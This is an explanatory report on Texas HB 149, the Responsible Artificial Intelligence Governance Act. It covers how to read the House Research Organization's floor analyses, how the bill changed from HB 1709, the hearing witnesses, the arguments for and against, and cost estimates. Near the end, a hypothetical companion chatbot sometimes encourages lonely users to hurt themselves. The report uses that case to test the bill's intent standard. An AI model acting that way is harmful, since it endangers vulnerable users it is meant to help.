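# The Texas House Research Organization's Analysis of HB 149, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act

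## What the House Research Organization's analysis is and how to read it

House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), is a Texas law on the use of artificial intelligence systems. It carries civil penalties and took effect on January 1, 2026. The House Research Organization (HRO), the research office of the Texas House of Representatives, analyzed the bill for members in its report for Tuesday, April 22, 2025, the day the House was scheduled to debate it.

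The HRO writes its analyses before the vote. Each one follows a standard format of a few pages, with a digest of the bill, the names of the people who took a side in committee, and the arguments for and against. An analysis is a useful record of a bill at one moment, but it is easy to misquote because the HRO does not explain the format's conventions on the page.

The House Research Organization's *Daily Floor Report* (2025) for April 22 has two parts, and the analysis of HB 149 should be in the first. Part Two starts on page 72 with HB 467 and covers 31 bills, none of them HB 149. The Texas Legislature's *Daily House Calendar* (2025) lists HB 149 sixth among the 44 bills on the General State Calendar, eight places ahead of HB 467. Part Two follows the calendar's order. If Part One does too, HB 149 is the eighth of its fifteen measures, somewhere in the first 71 pages.

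### The office and its overseers

The House Research Organization describes itself in *About the HRO* as a nonpartisan administrative department of the House Business Office. The full House elects a steering committee of 15 House members, which sets the organization's policy, approves its budget and is supposed to keep its reports objective. In April 2025, Gary VanDeaver chaired the committee and Alma Allen was vice chair.

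The office answers to a committee of legislators whose own bills it analyzes. VanDeaver's HB 18, on rural health care, was second on the General State Calendar that same Tuesday, and HB 1442, by committee member Donna Howard, was further down. Having the whole House choose the committee and using the same template for every bill both work against favoritism.

The HRO analyzes the bills on the main House calendars and leaves out only local and consent bills, so its analysis of HB 149 does not mean it singled the bill out as important. On the same day, it also analyzed bills about cavern injuries and about reports by beer distributors.

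The House Research Organization (HRO) states that its publications are not an official part of the legislative process and do not express the views of the House. It also states that the arguments in them are not the opinions of the HRO or its researchers, who gather them from "a broad range of sources". Anyone who cites one of these analyses as evidence that "the Texas House warned" or "the HRO argued" something has misread it.

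### Where the analysis falls in the life of a bill

The House Research Organization's *How a bill becomes law* (2025) explains that Texas legislators may freely introduce bills during the first 60 days of a regular session. In 2025 that period ended on March 14, the day Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed HB 149. At first reading, a clerk reads out the bill's caption and the committee the speaker has chosen for it. The committee usually holds a public hearing, and it may replace the bill's whole text with a committee substitute on the same subject. The House debates and amends the bill at second reading and takes its final vote at third reading. The Senate then runs its own committee stage and readings. If senators change the text, the House can concur, or accept the changes. If it refuses, the bill goes to a conference committee with five members from each chamber, according to Texas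 Policy Research's *Process for House Bills* (2023). The governor can sign the final bill, veto it, or let it become law by doing nothing. The House concurred with the Senate's changes to HB 149, and the governor signed it on June 22, 2025, according to the legislative tracker Plural Policy.

The HRO writes its analysis after a committee reports a bill and before second reading. By then, committees have screened out the weakest bills. In the 2023 session, House committees reported favorably on 2,200 of the 5,619 House bills and joint resolutions introduced. With rare exceptions, then, the bills in a floor report already have the support of a committee majority, and many have unanimous committee support. The lopsided votes at the top of most analyses reflect this screening as much as the bills' merits.

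The timing also determines which text the HRO describes. According to the House Research Organization's *Search Bill Analyses by Legislature*, its analyses cover a bill as the House committee reported it and leave out anything that happens later on the House floor, in the Senate or in conference. For HB 149, that is the House committee substitute, CSHB 149. A month later a Senate committee replaced the text again, and the House accepted the Senate's changes. The HRO's digest is good evidence of what House members had in front of them on April 22, but anyone who wants to know what Texas law now requires has to read the final text.

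The abbreviation CSHB 149 could also refer to two different texts, because the Senate's clerks headed their own committee's version "Committee Substitute for H.B. No. 149" too, as the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) shows. Here CSHB 149 always means the House version.

### The parts of an analysis

Each analysis starts with a header giving the bill's number, its author and the stage it has reached. If the committee wrote a substitute, the header also gives the substitute's number and the member who offered it. "Subject" is a one-line description. "Committee" gives the committee's name and recommendation. "Vote" lists the committee members under ayes, nays and absent.

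Under "Witnesses", the HRO lists people as for the bill, against it or "on" it, meaning neutral. State employees who appear as experts for their agencies are always listed as "on" because House rules bar them from taking a side in that role. Within each group, the HRO separates those who spoke from those who "registered, but did not testify", meaning they recorded a position but did not speak at the hearing. A long list of names under "for" or "against" may therefore include one speaker or none. The listed positions are still sworn statements, and the witness list and the committee vote are the only parts of the standard format that connect a named person to a side.

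The "Digest" follows, sometimes after a short background passage. It describes what the bill would do and when it would take effect, in the conditional and without comment. The "Supporters say" and "Critics say" sections come next, followed by "Notes" if there is something to add. The HRO uses the notes to report cost estimates, which the Legislative Budget Board prepares for the legislature.

### Two analyses from the same day

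HB 1846 would have created an advisory council to plan charging stations for electric trucks. The House Research Organization gives three paragraphs to the bill's supporters, who argue that Texas already ranks among the top states for electric trucks, that an interagency task force had recommended the step, and that a statewide plan would spare companies from dealing with differing local recommendations. It gives two short paragraphs to critics, who call the council an unnecessary state entity, want private companies to handle the industry's needs, and say other states found similar programs costly. The critics also want more detail on what would qualify someone to serve on the council.

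The analysis does not attach names to any of these arguments. The text under "Supporters say" states as fact that the bill "would position the state at the forefront of innovation", without a qualifier such as "they believe". Only the heading in the margin attributes the claim to supporters, so the sentence quoted without it looks like the finding of a nonpartisan research office.

The witness list does not show who made the arguments. Six people registered against HB 1846, several of them from the Harris County Republican Party, but none testified. The critics' case must therefore have come from something other than opposing testimony at the hearing, perhaps written material, conversations, or committee members, but the analysis does not indicate which. Crediting the first organization listed under "against" with the first argument under "Critics say" would be a mistake.

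The analysis includes two statements about cost that seem to conflict. Supporters say that the Texas Department of Transportation expected the state's costs for maintaining the council to be minimal. In the notes, the HRO reports the Legislative Budget Board's estimate that the bill would cost the state about $4.2 million in general revenue and related funds over the two-year budget period. The two statements may count different things, but the HRO does not try to reconcile them. It reports what each side argues and leaves members to decide which to believe. A reader who stops at the arguments will miss the Board's estimate, the figure that bears most directly on the supporters' claim about cost.

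The analyses can also contain small errors. The digest of HB 1846, for example, twice calls the bill "CSHB 1848". The HRO produced more than 40 analyses for that day, so it is worth checking a number or date against the bill before relying on it.

HB 1442 is more closely connected to HB 149 because it came out of the same committee, Delivery of Government Efficiency, and Capriglione offered the substitute. It would require larger state agencies to broadcast their open meetings live and keep the recordings online for two years, and smaller ones to post recordings within a week. The committee approved it 12 to 0. One person registered against it but did not testify.

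Its "Critics say" section is a single sentence saying that the bill should also make agencies offer the recordings for download. A critic who says this wants the bill to do more, and might gladly vote for it. The criticism about council members' qualifications in HB 1846 is similar, since a sponsor could address it with an amendment. "Critics" in an HRO analysis need not be opponents of the bill. The HRO blurs this a little in its general account of its work, where it describes the section as arguments "against" a bill.

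This matters for a bill that regulates a technology, because one critic may think the rules go too far and another that they are too weak to do anything, and both will appear under the same heading without names. Counting the paragraphs on each side would therefore be meaningless. It is more useful to work out whether the person making each argument would want the bill killed, narrowed or strengthened, which requires the witness list and the groups' own publications.

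Sometimes the section is nearly empty. For HB 467 and a bill limiting liability at show caves, the HRO wrote "No concerns identified." This means the researchers found no concerns, but someone may still have objected. A bill can also face opposition without opposing witnesses. For example, two committee members voted against HB 1147, a job-skills pilot program, although no one had registered against it.

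### Other documents called "bill analysis"

A search for an analysis of HB 149 turns up several documents, most of which are not the HRO's. House committee staff must give members an analysis before the committee first considers a bill. After the committee acts, it may ask the Texas Legislative Council, the legislature's drafting and research agency, for another analysis to accompany its report. The bill's author may have a statement included in that second analysis. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of CSHB 149 is of this second kind. Capriglione's name is at the top because he wrote the bill, which doesn't mean he wrote the analysis.

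The Senate's research office, the Senate Research Center, also analyzed HB 149. Its *Bill Analysis* (2025) of April 30 covers the bill as the House passed it, and its *Bill Analysis* (2025) of May 20 covers the Senate committee's substitute. Like the House committee's document, both explain the bill's purpose and go through its provisions but don't set out a case against it.

| Analysis | Text of HB 149 it covers | Arguments against? |
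|---|---|---|
| House committee report | House committee substitute | No |
| HRO floor report, April 22 | House committee substitute | Yes, under "Critics say" |
| Senate Research Center, April 30 | Bill as the House passed it | No |
| Senate Research Center, May 20 | Senate committee substitute | No |

The House committee's analysis and both Senate analyses also open with the same words about the state's "opportunity to set standards" for responsible AI and the risks of leaving it unchecked. The House document puts this passage under "Background and Purpose", which sounds like neutral context, while the Senate Research Center puts it under "Author's / Sponsor's Statement of Intent". The Senate heading is more accurate. The passage is the sponsors' account of why Texas needed their bill, so its appearance in three official documents does not amount to three independent assessments.

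## How the bill changed from HB 1709 to the version the House debated

Before the 2025 session, then-Speaker Dade Phelan created a House select committee to study artificial intelligence, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption*. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, later wrote two bills with the same short title. He filed HB 1709 in December 2024, then abandoned it and filed HB 149 in March 2025. The Delivery of Government Efficiency committee, which he chaired, then rewrote HB 149 as CSHB 149.

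According to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor*, Capriglione said in the fall of 2024 that he wanted to create "a model, a red state model" for other states. Fortune (2025) compared HB 1709 with the California AI bill vetoed the previous September. The California bill dealt with catastrophic risks, while HB 1709 was mostly about discrimination.

### How HB 1709 worked

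Most of the duties in HB 1709 applied only to high-risk systems. The Texas Legislature's text of the bill defined a system as high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". A consequential decision was one that significantly affected someone's access to a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, schooling, parole or several other things the bill listed, or the terms on which they got it. The test for a substantial factor was fairly strict. The decision-maker had to consider the system's output, and the output had to be likely to change the outcome and weigh more than any other factor. A bank that used an AI score but gave more weight to income could have argued that its system wasn't high-risk.

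Capriglione was trying to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which HB 1709 defined as discrimination by an AI system in violation of existing state or federal law. The bill required companies to look for such discrimination before and during their use of a system, but it didn't make any new kind of discrimination illegal.

A developer of a high-risk system would have had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Before supplying the system to a customer, the developer would also have had to provide a written "High-Risk Report" covering the system's proper uses, known limitations, measured performance, and discrimination risks, as well as the type of data used to develop it and the steps taken against bias in that data.

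A deployer, the company putting the system to use, owed the same reasonable care and had more paperwork:

- a risk management policy, written before deployment
- an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification
- a notice telling consumers that they were dealing with an AI system, what it was for, which factors it would use, and how people and software shared the decision
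- a report to a state authority and to the people affected if the deployer learned that the system had discriminated

A deployer also took on a developer's duties if it put its own brand on a high-risk system or turned a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. Small businesses, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, were exempt from all of these requirements. Makers of open-source systems were also exempt if they published the systems' weights and took reasonable steps to keep others from using the systems for high-risk purposes without substantial changes.

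The attorney general could demand a company's risk policy and impact assessments if he had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. He had to give the company 30 days' notice before suing, and could not sue if the company fixed the problem and documented the fix within that time. A company that had carried out its duties under the bill was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general rebutted that presumption.

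HB 1709 also banned some uses of AI whether or not the system was high-risk. Several of these bans depended on what a system did or could do, as well as on what its maker intended. One covered manipulative techniques with "the objective or the effect" of distorting people's behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. Another covered any system "capable of producing" child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Read literally, this ban could have covered a general image generator even if its maker had tried to prevent such images.

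### The objections and the rewrite

Opposition began before Capriglione filed HB 1709. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*, a letter from a group of policy organizations about his draft, warned of "burdensome compliance costs" and compared the draft to regulation in California and Colorado. The letter had more than 20 signatories, according to Americans for Tax Reform. Its details may not all apply to HB 1709, but critics of the filed bill made much the same complaints.

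Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) argued that HB 1709, modeled on the European Union's AI Act, would impose the country's strictest state restrictions on AI across all industries. Reason Foundation's *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* predicted that the bill would discourage investment. HB 1709 wasn't limited to particular industries, but a company that didn't let AI dominate any of the listed decisions would have avoided most of the paperwork, and small businesses would have avoided all of it. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, considered the bill less onerous than proposals in California and Connecticut. The objection about cost is strongest for larger companies that used AI for hiring, lending or insurance, since they would have had to repeat the assessments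 every year.

MultiState attributes the rewrite to industry pushback against requirements that critics found vague and too broad. TCAI, an advocacy group for AI transparency, also describes "aggressive pushback" from the tech industry and free-market groups in *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). Capriglione's own statements are more guarded. According to Reform Austin, he had presented HB 1709 as the result of extensive collaboration with the public, industry, academics and advocacy groups. In a press statement reported by Texas Scorecard, he said AI called for "necessary care". In April he told NY1 (2025) that his work on HB 149 was "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk.

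Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a prominent critic of the earlier bill, called the new one "a sensible course correction" away from European-style regulation, though he still had concerns about its rules on content moderation, Pluribus News reported. At the committee's hearing on March 26, Czerniawski (2025), an analyst at the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, pointed out that Virginia's governor had just vetoed a bill similar to HB 1709. The veto gave House members a reason not to return to HB 1709, but it can't have prompted the rewrite, because Capriglione had already refiled his bill.

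### The three texts compared

| | HB 1709 (December 2024) | HB 149 as filed (March 14, 2025) | CSHB 149 (April 10, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems; small businesses exempt | Anyone doing business in Texas or developing, distributing or deploying AI there; no small-business exemption | Much the same, but insurers already under insurance discrimination rules are exempt from the discrimination ban |
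| Main duties on private companies | Reasonable care, reports, impact assessments, risk policies | Avoid banned uses; explain certain harmful decisions and allow appeals | Avoid banned uses |
| Proof for discrimination | Breach of a duty; no intent needed | Intent to discriminate unlawfully; disparate impact alone is not enough | Same as filed |
| Disclosure to consumers | By companies, for high-risk systems that interact with consumers | By government agencies | By government agencies |
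| Banned uses | Harmful manipulation, social scoring, inferring sensitive traits from biometrics, exploiting personal traits to cause harm, systems capable of making unlawful sexual images | Inciting self-harm, violence or crime; deceptive trade practices; government social scoring; political viewpoint discrimination; intentional unlawful discrimination; systems meant solely for unlawful sexual images | Same as filed, without deceptive trade practices |
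| Identifying people by biometric data | Ban on systems built with biometric identifiers and gathered images | Ban for government only, where it would infringe rights | Ban for government only, without consent and where it would infringe rights |
| Time to cure | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Penalty per curable violation | $50,000–$100,000 (more for banned uses) | $10,000–$12,000 | $10,000–$12,000 |
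| Penalty per uncurable violation | $80,000–$200,000 | $80,000–$200,000 | $80,000–$200,000 |
| Penalty for continuing violations | $2,000–$40,000 a day | $2,000–$40,000 a day | $2,000–$40,000 a day |
| AI council | Advisory opinions and some rulemaking | Reports and training; no rulemaking; budget cap | Reports and training; no binding rules; no budget cap |
| Sandbox | Up to 36 months, extendable | Up to 36 months, extendable | Up to 36 months, extendable; bans still apply |
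| Local rules displaced | Those on high-risk systems | Those on any AI system | Those on any AI system |

HB 149 places fewer duties on private companies than HB 1709. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) noted that it removed many of the requirements on developers, deployers and distributors. But the Texas Legislature's text of HB 149 as filed is broader in two respects. It omits HB 1709's exemption for small businesses, and it overrides city and county rules on every kind of AI system, while HB 1709 would have overridden only rules on high-risk systems.

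Capriglione kept one significant consumer right from HB 1709 in HB 149. A person could appeal an AI system's decision that harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, and get an explanation from the deployer. This right applied to decisions by any AI system because HB 149 had no high-risk category, but the committee removed the right from the bill.

Representative Salman Bhojani offered the committee's substitute, and the committee approved it unanimously, according to the Texas Civil Justice League. The substitute, CSHB 149, gives the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the AI rules, though licensing agencies can impose follow-up sanctions, and it bars private lawsuits under those rules. It also moves the power to set penalties from the attorney general to the courts.

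The committee also made the defenses more generous. In the filed bill, a company could defend itself by showing that it had discovered and cured a violation through testing, user feedback or similar means. The substitute's clause requires only that the company discover the violation in one of these ways. The Texas Legislature's committee analysis describes the two sets of circumstances as "substantially similar", which is accurate about the methods of discovery but omits the change to the cure requirement.

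NetChoice, a tech industry group, testified that the filed bill's rules on political viewpoint discrimination would reopen a dispute over content moderation that Texas had already litigated in the Supreme Court. The committee kept the rules but exempted speech that violates a developer's or deployer's publicly available terms of service. Because platforms write their own terms, this exemption weakens the rules considerably.

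Some published summaries describe the substitute incorrectly. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149* states that the committee dropped the sandbox, the rules on censorship by platforms and the council's inquiries into the influence of tech companies. All three are in CSHB 149. The sandbox has its own chapter, and the committee analysis describes it at length. Texas Policy Research even criticizes the sandbox's cost later on the same page. It also describes the bill as focused on biometric data and data processors. That description fits the opening sections of CSHB 149, which amend existing privacy law, but not the new AI rules that follow them.

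The refiled bill's disclosure duty and ban on social scoring apply only to government, but its bans on incitement, discrimination, viewpoint discrimination and unlawful sexual images apply to private companies too. TCAI therefore also overstates the change when it says the refiled bill was largely limited to government AI.

### From duties of care to banned purposes

HB 1709 would have required a company to take precautions if its AI system influenced important enough decisions, even if the company meant well and nothing had gone wrong. CSHB 149 drops this category of decisions and, for private companies, mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain bad purposes. A company without those purposes has little to do in advance.

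HB 1709 banned systems capable of producing unlawful sexual images, while CSHB 149 bans developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing them. To decide intent, a court must consider the system's marketing materials and terms of use. The maker of a general image generator would have had reason to worry under HB 1709 but has very little under CSHB 149. Someone who builds a tool mostly for unlawful images also has very little reason to worry under CSHB 149 if they can point to one genuine other use.

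The change also affects what evidence exists when the attorney general starts investigating. HB 1709 would have required companies to write impact assessments in advance, which he could then request. CSHB 149 lets him demand descriptions of a system's purpose, data, performance and safeguards after he receives a complaint, but companies don't have to prepare them beforehand.

The substitute keeps one element of the old approach, a presumption that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care.

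### A résumé-screening tool under HB 1709 and CSHB 149

Suppose a large Texas employer buys a tool that scores résumés and automatically rejects the lowest-scoring applicants. The developer trained it on records of past hires, most of them men, and it rejects women at a noticeably higher rate than men. Nobody at either company intended this.

Under HB 1709, the tool looks like a high-risk system, because its score decides which applicants advance and the bill lists "an employment opportunity" among the consequential decisions. However, the bill defines those decisions by their effect on a "consumer", a term that excludes anyone acting in an "employment context". The employer could argue that the exclusion covers job applicants. The attorney general could answer that the reference to employment opportunities would then have almost no effect. His reading seems better, but he would have had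 to win that argument before any of the duties applied.

If he won, the developer would have had to give the employer a High-Risk Report that included known limitations that could lead to discrimination. The employer would have needed a risk policy and a yearly impact assessment, and both companies would have had to use reasonable care. A competent assessment would probably have compared rejection rates for men and women and found the gap.

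The attorney general could then have brought a case without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The simplest case would be that the employer never did an assessment, which requires no proof that the tool harmed anyone. A harder case would be that the employer didn't take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable risk of unlawful discrimination. The difference in rejection rates wouldn't be enough to prove that case, because HB 1709 relied on existing discrimination law. Under Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act, an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The employer would also have had 30 days to fix any violations before facing a fine of $50,000 to $100,000 for each one that remained.

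Under CSHB 149, neither company has to assess the tool for bias, and the employer doesn't have to tell applicants about the tool. The attorney general would have to prove that someone developed or deployed it "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against women. The gap in rejection rates isn't enough by itself to prove intent, and this example includes no other evidence, so he would lose.

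He could use the gap alongside other evidence, such as an email from a manager asking for fewer female candidates. The case is harder if an employer discovers the gap and keeps using the tool because it saves money. CSHB 149 doesn't define intent, so a court would have to decide whether knowingly accepting the result counts as intent.

The attorney general might also struggle to investigate. Under CSHB 149, he can demand information only after someone files a complaint through a website for consumers, and the substitute keeps the definition of "consumer" that excludes people acting in an employment context. A rejected job applicant could still sue under existing employment law, since the bill's disparate impact clause applies only to its own ban on discrimination.

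## The arguments for and against the bill in April 2025

Repeated searches did not find Part One of the April 22 floor report, which should contain the HRO's arguments on HB 149. The arguments below come from the hearing record, other official documents, press coverage and the groups' own statements, so they cannot be attributed to the HRO. A sentence beginning "Supporters say" in The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) resembles an HRO heading, but it is the newspaper's own summary, published a month after the House debate.

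Most of the advocacy groups that took a public position on the bill favor free markets, but they disagreed about it. Some thought a light state law would give AI companies stable rules and protect them from lawsuits. Others expected that passing any AI law would lead the state to expand its role. Fewer people argued publicly that the bill was too weak, although its text offers considerable support for that argument.

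### Who took a side at the hearing

The committee heard testimony on March 26, twelve days after Capriglione filed the bill. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) gives each witness's position but not the reasons for it.

| Position | Testified | Registered without testifying |
|---|---|---|
| For | David Dunmoyer, Texas Public Policy Foundation; Tanner Jones, Cicero Action; Haseeb Abdullah, as an individual | Clifford Sparks, City of Dallas; Lisa Atkinson, as an individual |
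| Against | James Czerniawski, Americans for Prosperity | None |
| On | Albert Betts, Insurance Council of Texas; Glenn Hamer, Texas Association of Business; Renzo Soto, TechNet | Dallas Regional Chamber; Texas e-Health Alliance; three officials of the Department of Information Resources; Darren Ferguson, as an individual |

Czerniawski was the only recorded opponent, but NetChoice objected to the rules on political viewpoint discrimination. NetChoice is not among the seven witnesses who testified, so it probably sent the committee written testimony.

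The City of Dallas registered in favor of the bill, even though it would override any rules the city made about AI. The House Research Organization also lists both individual supporters as witnesses on HB 1442, the open-meetings bill from the same committee, so they may be regular witnesses there with no particular stake in AI.

The witnesses listed as "on" the bill had different reasons for staying neutral. The three state officials had to, as agency experts. The Texas Association of Business, TechNet (a trade group for technology companies) and the Insurance Council could have registered against the bill but chose not to. They may still have disliked it, since a witness "on" a bill can criticize it as sharply as an opponent does, and a trade group that wants a few clauses changed often has more to gain by negotiating with the bill's author than by opposing him.

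Their neutrality is still informative because the tech industry had fought HB 1709. Three months later, no business association opposed the replacement bill at its hearing. The most likely explanation is that Capriglione had already removed the reports and impact assessments that companies objected to most.

The business groups also still wanted changes. The Texas Legislature's *Summary of Committee Action* (2025) shows that the committee took up its substitute on April 2, a week after the testimony, so the witnesses were discussing the filed bill, before the committee dropped the right to appeal and added the exemption for insurers. A reasonable guess is that the Insurance Council asked for that exemption.

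### The case for the bill

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research institute in Austin, made the fullest public case for the bill. Its *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House* credits the bill with "regulatory certainty", a new sandbox program and protection against "timely [presumably time-consuming], expensive lawsuits".

The point about lawsuits is the easiest to confirm, because CSHB 149 bars private suits under its AI rules. Someone injured by a product could still sue under any other law that covered the injury. The ban also disadvantages consumers, because a person harmed by a system that breaks the AI rules can file a complaint but must rely on the attorney general to pursue it.

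The claim that the bill would provide regulatory certainty is partly accurate. A company operating in Houston and Dallas would follow one set of AI rules instead of a separate ordinance in each city, and most companies could tell quickly that none of the bans applied to them. The bill would give less certainty to a company whose product causes unintended harm, because the bill doesn't define intent. Texas also can't control what other states or Congress will require, so a company selling nationally would gain less than one selling only in Texas.

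The sandbox is harder to assess. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas House Bill HB149* (2025), the text of the House substitute, the bans still apply to participants. The substitute places few other duties on private companies, so the sandbox has little to suspend in TRAIGA itself. Its benefit is that participants can test a system without a license or registration that other Texas laws would require. A company developing a tool for a licensed profession might find that valuable, but the seller of an ordinary résumé screener probably wouldn't apply.

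Other supporters emphasized protecting the public. According to the Texas Tribune, they wanted a first step against racial profiling, privacy violations and opaque government decisions. CSHB 149 addresses each of these, though often less fully than that summary implies.

The Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL) explains that the substitute amends the state's biometric privacy law. A company could not assume that someone consents to the capture of their biometric identifiers, such as face geometry, for a commercial purpose just because their picture is online. This would remove an obvious excuse for scraping photographs. But the same part of the bill exempts AI training unless the purpose is to identify particular people, so a developer could still use many of those photographs to build a model.

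The provision that comes closest to addressing racial profiling stops government bodies from identifying people through biometric data without consent, but only where doing so would infringe their rights. A police department could keep using face recognition if it believed its use was lawful. The biometric rule wouldn't apply to software that sent more patrols to certain neighborhoods based on past arrests. The discrimination ban might apply, but only with proof that someone intended to discriminate.

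The claim about opaque government decisions is the weakest. A state agency would have to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, which would help someone typing questions into an agency's chatbot. But if a program scores someone's benefits application in the background, the requirement would do little for the applicant, who never interacts with the program. Even with a chatbot, the agency would only have to disclose that the system is AI, not explain how it reached an answer. The filed bill included a right to an explanation that would have come much closer to solving this problem, but the committee had removed it.

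Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked the bill for a different reason. He told The Texas Tribune in May that it "focuses on real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios". He is right about the subject matter. The bans cover harms such as sexual deepfakes, discrimination and encouragement of self-harm, and none deals with an AI system escaping human control. Someone who takes that risk seriously would consider this a gap, but nobody at the Texas hearing represented an organization known for making that argument. The bill's focus on real harms also doesn't settle whether it would prevent many of them.

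### Critics who thought the bill went too far

Czerniawski's comparison with Virginia's vetoed bill was already partly out of date, because HB 149 as filed had no category of high-risk systems and required no impact assessments. He had a better case against the right to an explanation. As filed, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* would have required deployers of every size to be able to explain their systems' harmful decisions. After the committee deleted that right, the bill bore little resemblance to Virginia's.

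Other critics argued, according to NY1, that the bill could make American developers lose an advantage over rivals such as China. This concern is hard to connect to CSHB 149, which would not require a company training a large model in Texas to register it, test it or file anything about it. The bill would bar the company from building the model for certain purposes, but no serious competitor to a Chinese laboratory needs to build one for those purposes. NY1 also calls the new AI council an "oversight" body, which makes an advisory council sound more threatening to developers than it was.

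The argument about competition is more plausible when it is about the combined effect of state laws. If every state passes its own AI law, developers have to follow all of them, and the cost of keeping track adds up even when each law is mild. HB 149 would add one more law, but this is an argument for a single national rule, and it applies much more strongly to states that require regular assessments.

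The most detailed objections came from Texas Policy Research, which rates bills against five principles. Its *HB 149 Legislative Priority* recommends "Vote No; Amend" and rates the bill negatively on free enterprise, property rights, limited government and individual liberty, and positively only on personal responsibility. In a later article, *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*, the group says it opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it substantially. It wanted the bill narrowed and might have accepted a different version.

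Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI*, written after the House vote, criticizes many of that session's AI proposals for "steep costs, vague mandates, and a creeping expansion of state authority". It proposes exempting small businesses and open-source developers from HB 149 and adding a sunset date, on which the law would expire unless the legislature renewed it.

HB 1709 had exemptions for small businesses and open-source software, and Capriglione left both out of HB 149. They made sense in the earlier bill because its main burden was paperwork, which costs a ten-person company proportionally much more than it costs a bank. CSHB 149 consists mostly of prohibitions. Exempting small businesses from those would allow a small company, but not a large one, to design a system for discriminating against women. Similarly, an open-source exemption would cover someone who published a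 model built solely to make unlawful sexual images. Ordinary open-source developers have no such purpose, so they wouldn't violate the ban even without an exemption.

Small companies have one legitimate worry, which is that they might have to pay lawyers even if they had done nothing wrong, because the attorney general could demand information about a system after receiving a complaint. Lawmakers could have addressed this by letting small businesses answer fewer questions, without exempting them from the bans.

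The sunset date is a more sensible request. AI changes quickly, and a date would force legislators to check whether the bans were still useful. But it would also make the rules less predictable. That is awkward for free-market groups as a whole, because the Texas Public Policy Foundation praised the bill for giving companies certainty, while Texas Policy Research wanted to make sure that it could lapse. Whether a sunset is worthwhile depends on whether a reader worries more about a bad rule staying in force or a tolerable one expiring.

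The "creeping expansion" objection is fair about the direction of change, since the bill would create a council, a sandbox and a new job for the attorney general, but it is less convincing about the scale. The council can't make binding rules, companies join the sandbox voluntarily, and the attorney general can't investigate until someone complains. The objection depends mostly on later legislatures adding duties to this structure. That could happen, but legislators could also write those duties into a new bill, as Capriglione did with HB 1709.

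The critics have a stronger point about vagueness. The Texas Tribune reported warnings that the bill might create legal uncertainty unless lawmakers clarified some of its language. Intent is the obvious candidate for clarification, because nearly every ban on private companies depends on it. Another is the presumption of reasonable care left over from HB 1709. The Tribune gives the maximum fine as $100,000, but CSHB 149 allowed up to $200,000 for a violation that a company couldn't cure. The 60-day cure period considerably reduces the risk of a fine, since a company that misread the law could usually correct the violation before paying anything.

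### The case that the bill did too little

None of the seven people who testified represented a consumer, labor or civil rights organization. The hearing record therefore contains little of the opposite criticism, that CSHB 149 placed too few requirements on companies, but this is not evidence that the criticism was weak.

The best evidence for the objection to the bill's intent requirement comes from the bill's own supporting documents. According to the House committee's analysis of CSHB 149, witnesses had raised concerns about AI systems that may "inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". A company that perpetuates bias by accident or makes an honest error doesn't intend to discriminate, so it wouldn't violate the discrimination ban. The analysis therefore gives accidental harm as a reason for passing a bill whose main rules for private companies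 cover deliberate harm.

A companion chatbot, like the résumé-screening tool that rejects women more often than men, can cause harm its developer didn't intend. Suppose a company builds a chatbot for lonely people, and in long conversations it sometimes encourages users to hurt themselves. Launching it doesn't violate CSHB 149 because the company didn't design it to do that. The company then receives several reports of such conversations but leaves the chatbot running because a fix would make it less popular. The attorney general could argue that the company by then meant to accept the harm. The company could answer that tolerating a result is different from aiming at it, and CSHB 149 gives a court little help in choosing between these arguments. A duty to use reasonable care, like the one HB 1709 placed on high-risk systems, would suit this case better, although HB 1709 applied that duty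 to discrimination and might not have covered the chatbot.

In June, MultiState called the bill that passed "a retreat from robust regulation" and a victory for industry groups. Most of that retreat had already happened by April 22.

Supporters had reasonable answers. A company that discriminates by accident may still be breaking employment, housing or lending law, and CSHB 149 doesn't change the standards in those laws. An intent requirement also protects a company whose AI system discriminates despite its precautions. And a stronger bill might have stalled, as HB 1709 did.

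The first of these answers has merit, but existing law helps only people who know they have been harmed. An applicant who receives a form rejection can't see that the software rejected women at a higher rate, and CSHB 149 doesn't require anyone to check. This is the most serious objection to the substitute, and neither the cure period nor the sandbox addresses it.

### What the bill would cost

The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) estimates that HB 149 would cost the state $24,937,448 in general revenue and related funds over the two years ending August 31, 2027. The note is dated May 26 and covers the bill as the Senate passed it. For their debate, House members would have had an earlier note on the House committee's version, which LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists with the date April 6. The two estimates were probably close, since Texas Policy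 Research put the cost at "over $25 million" after the House vote.

The Legislative Budget Board notes that the bill "would make no appropriation" and could only provide the legal basis for one, so legislators would have to fund the work separately in the budget.

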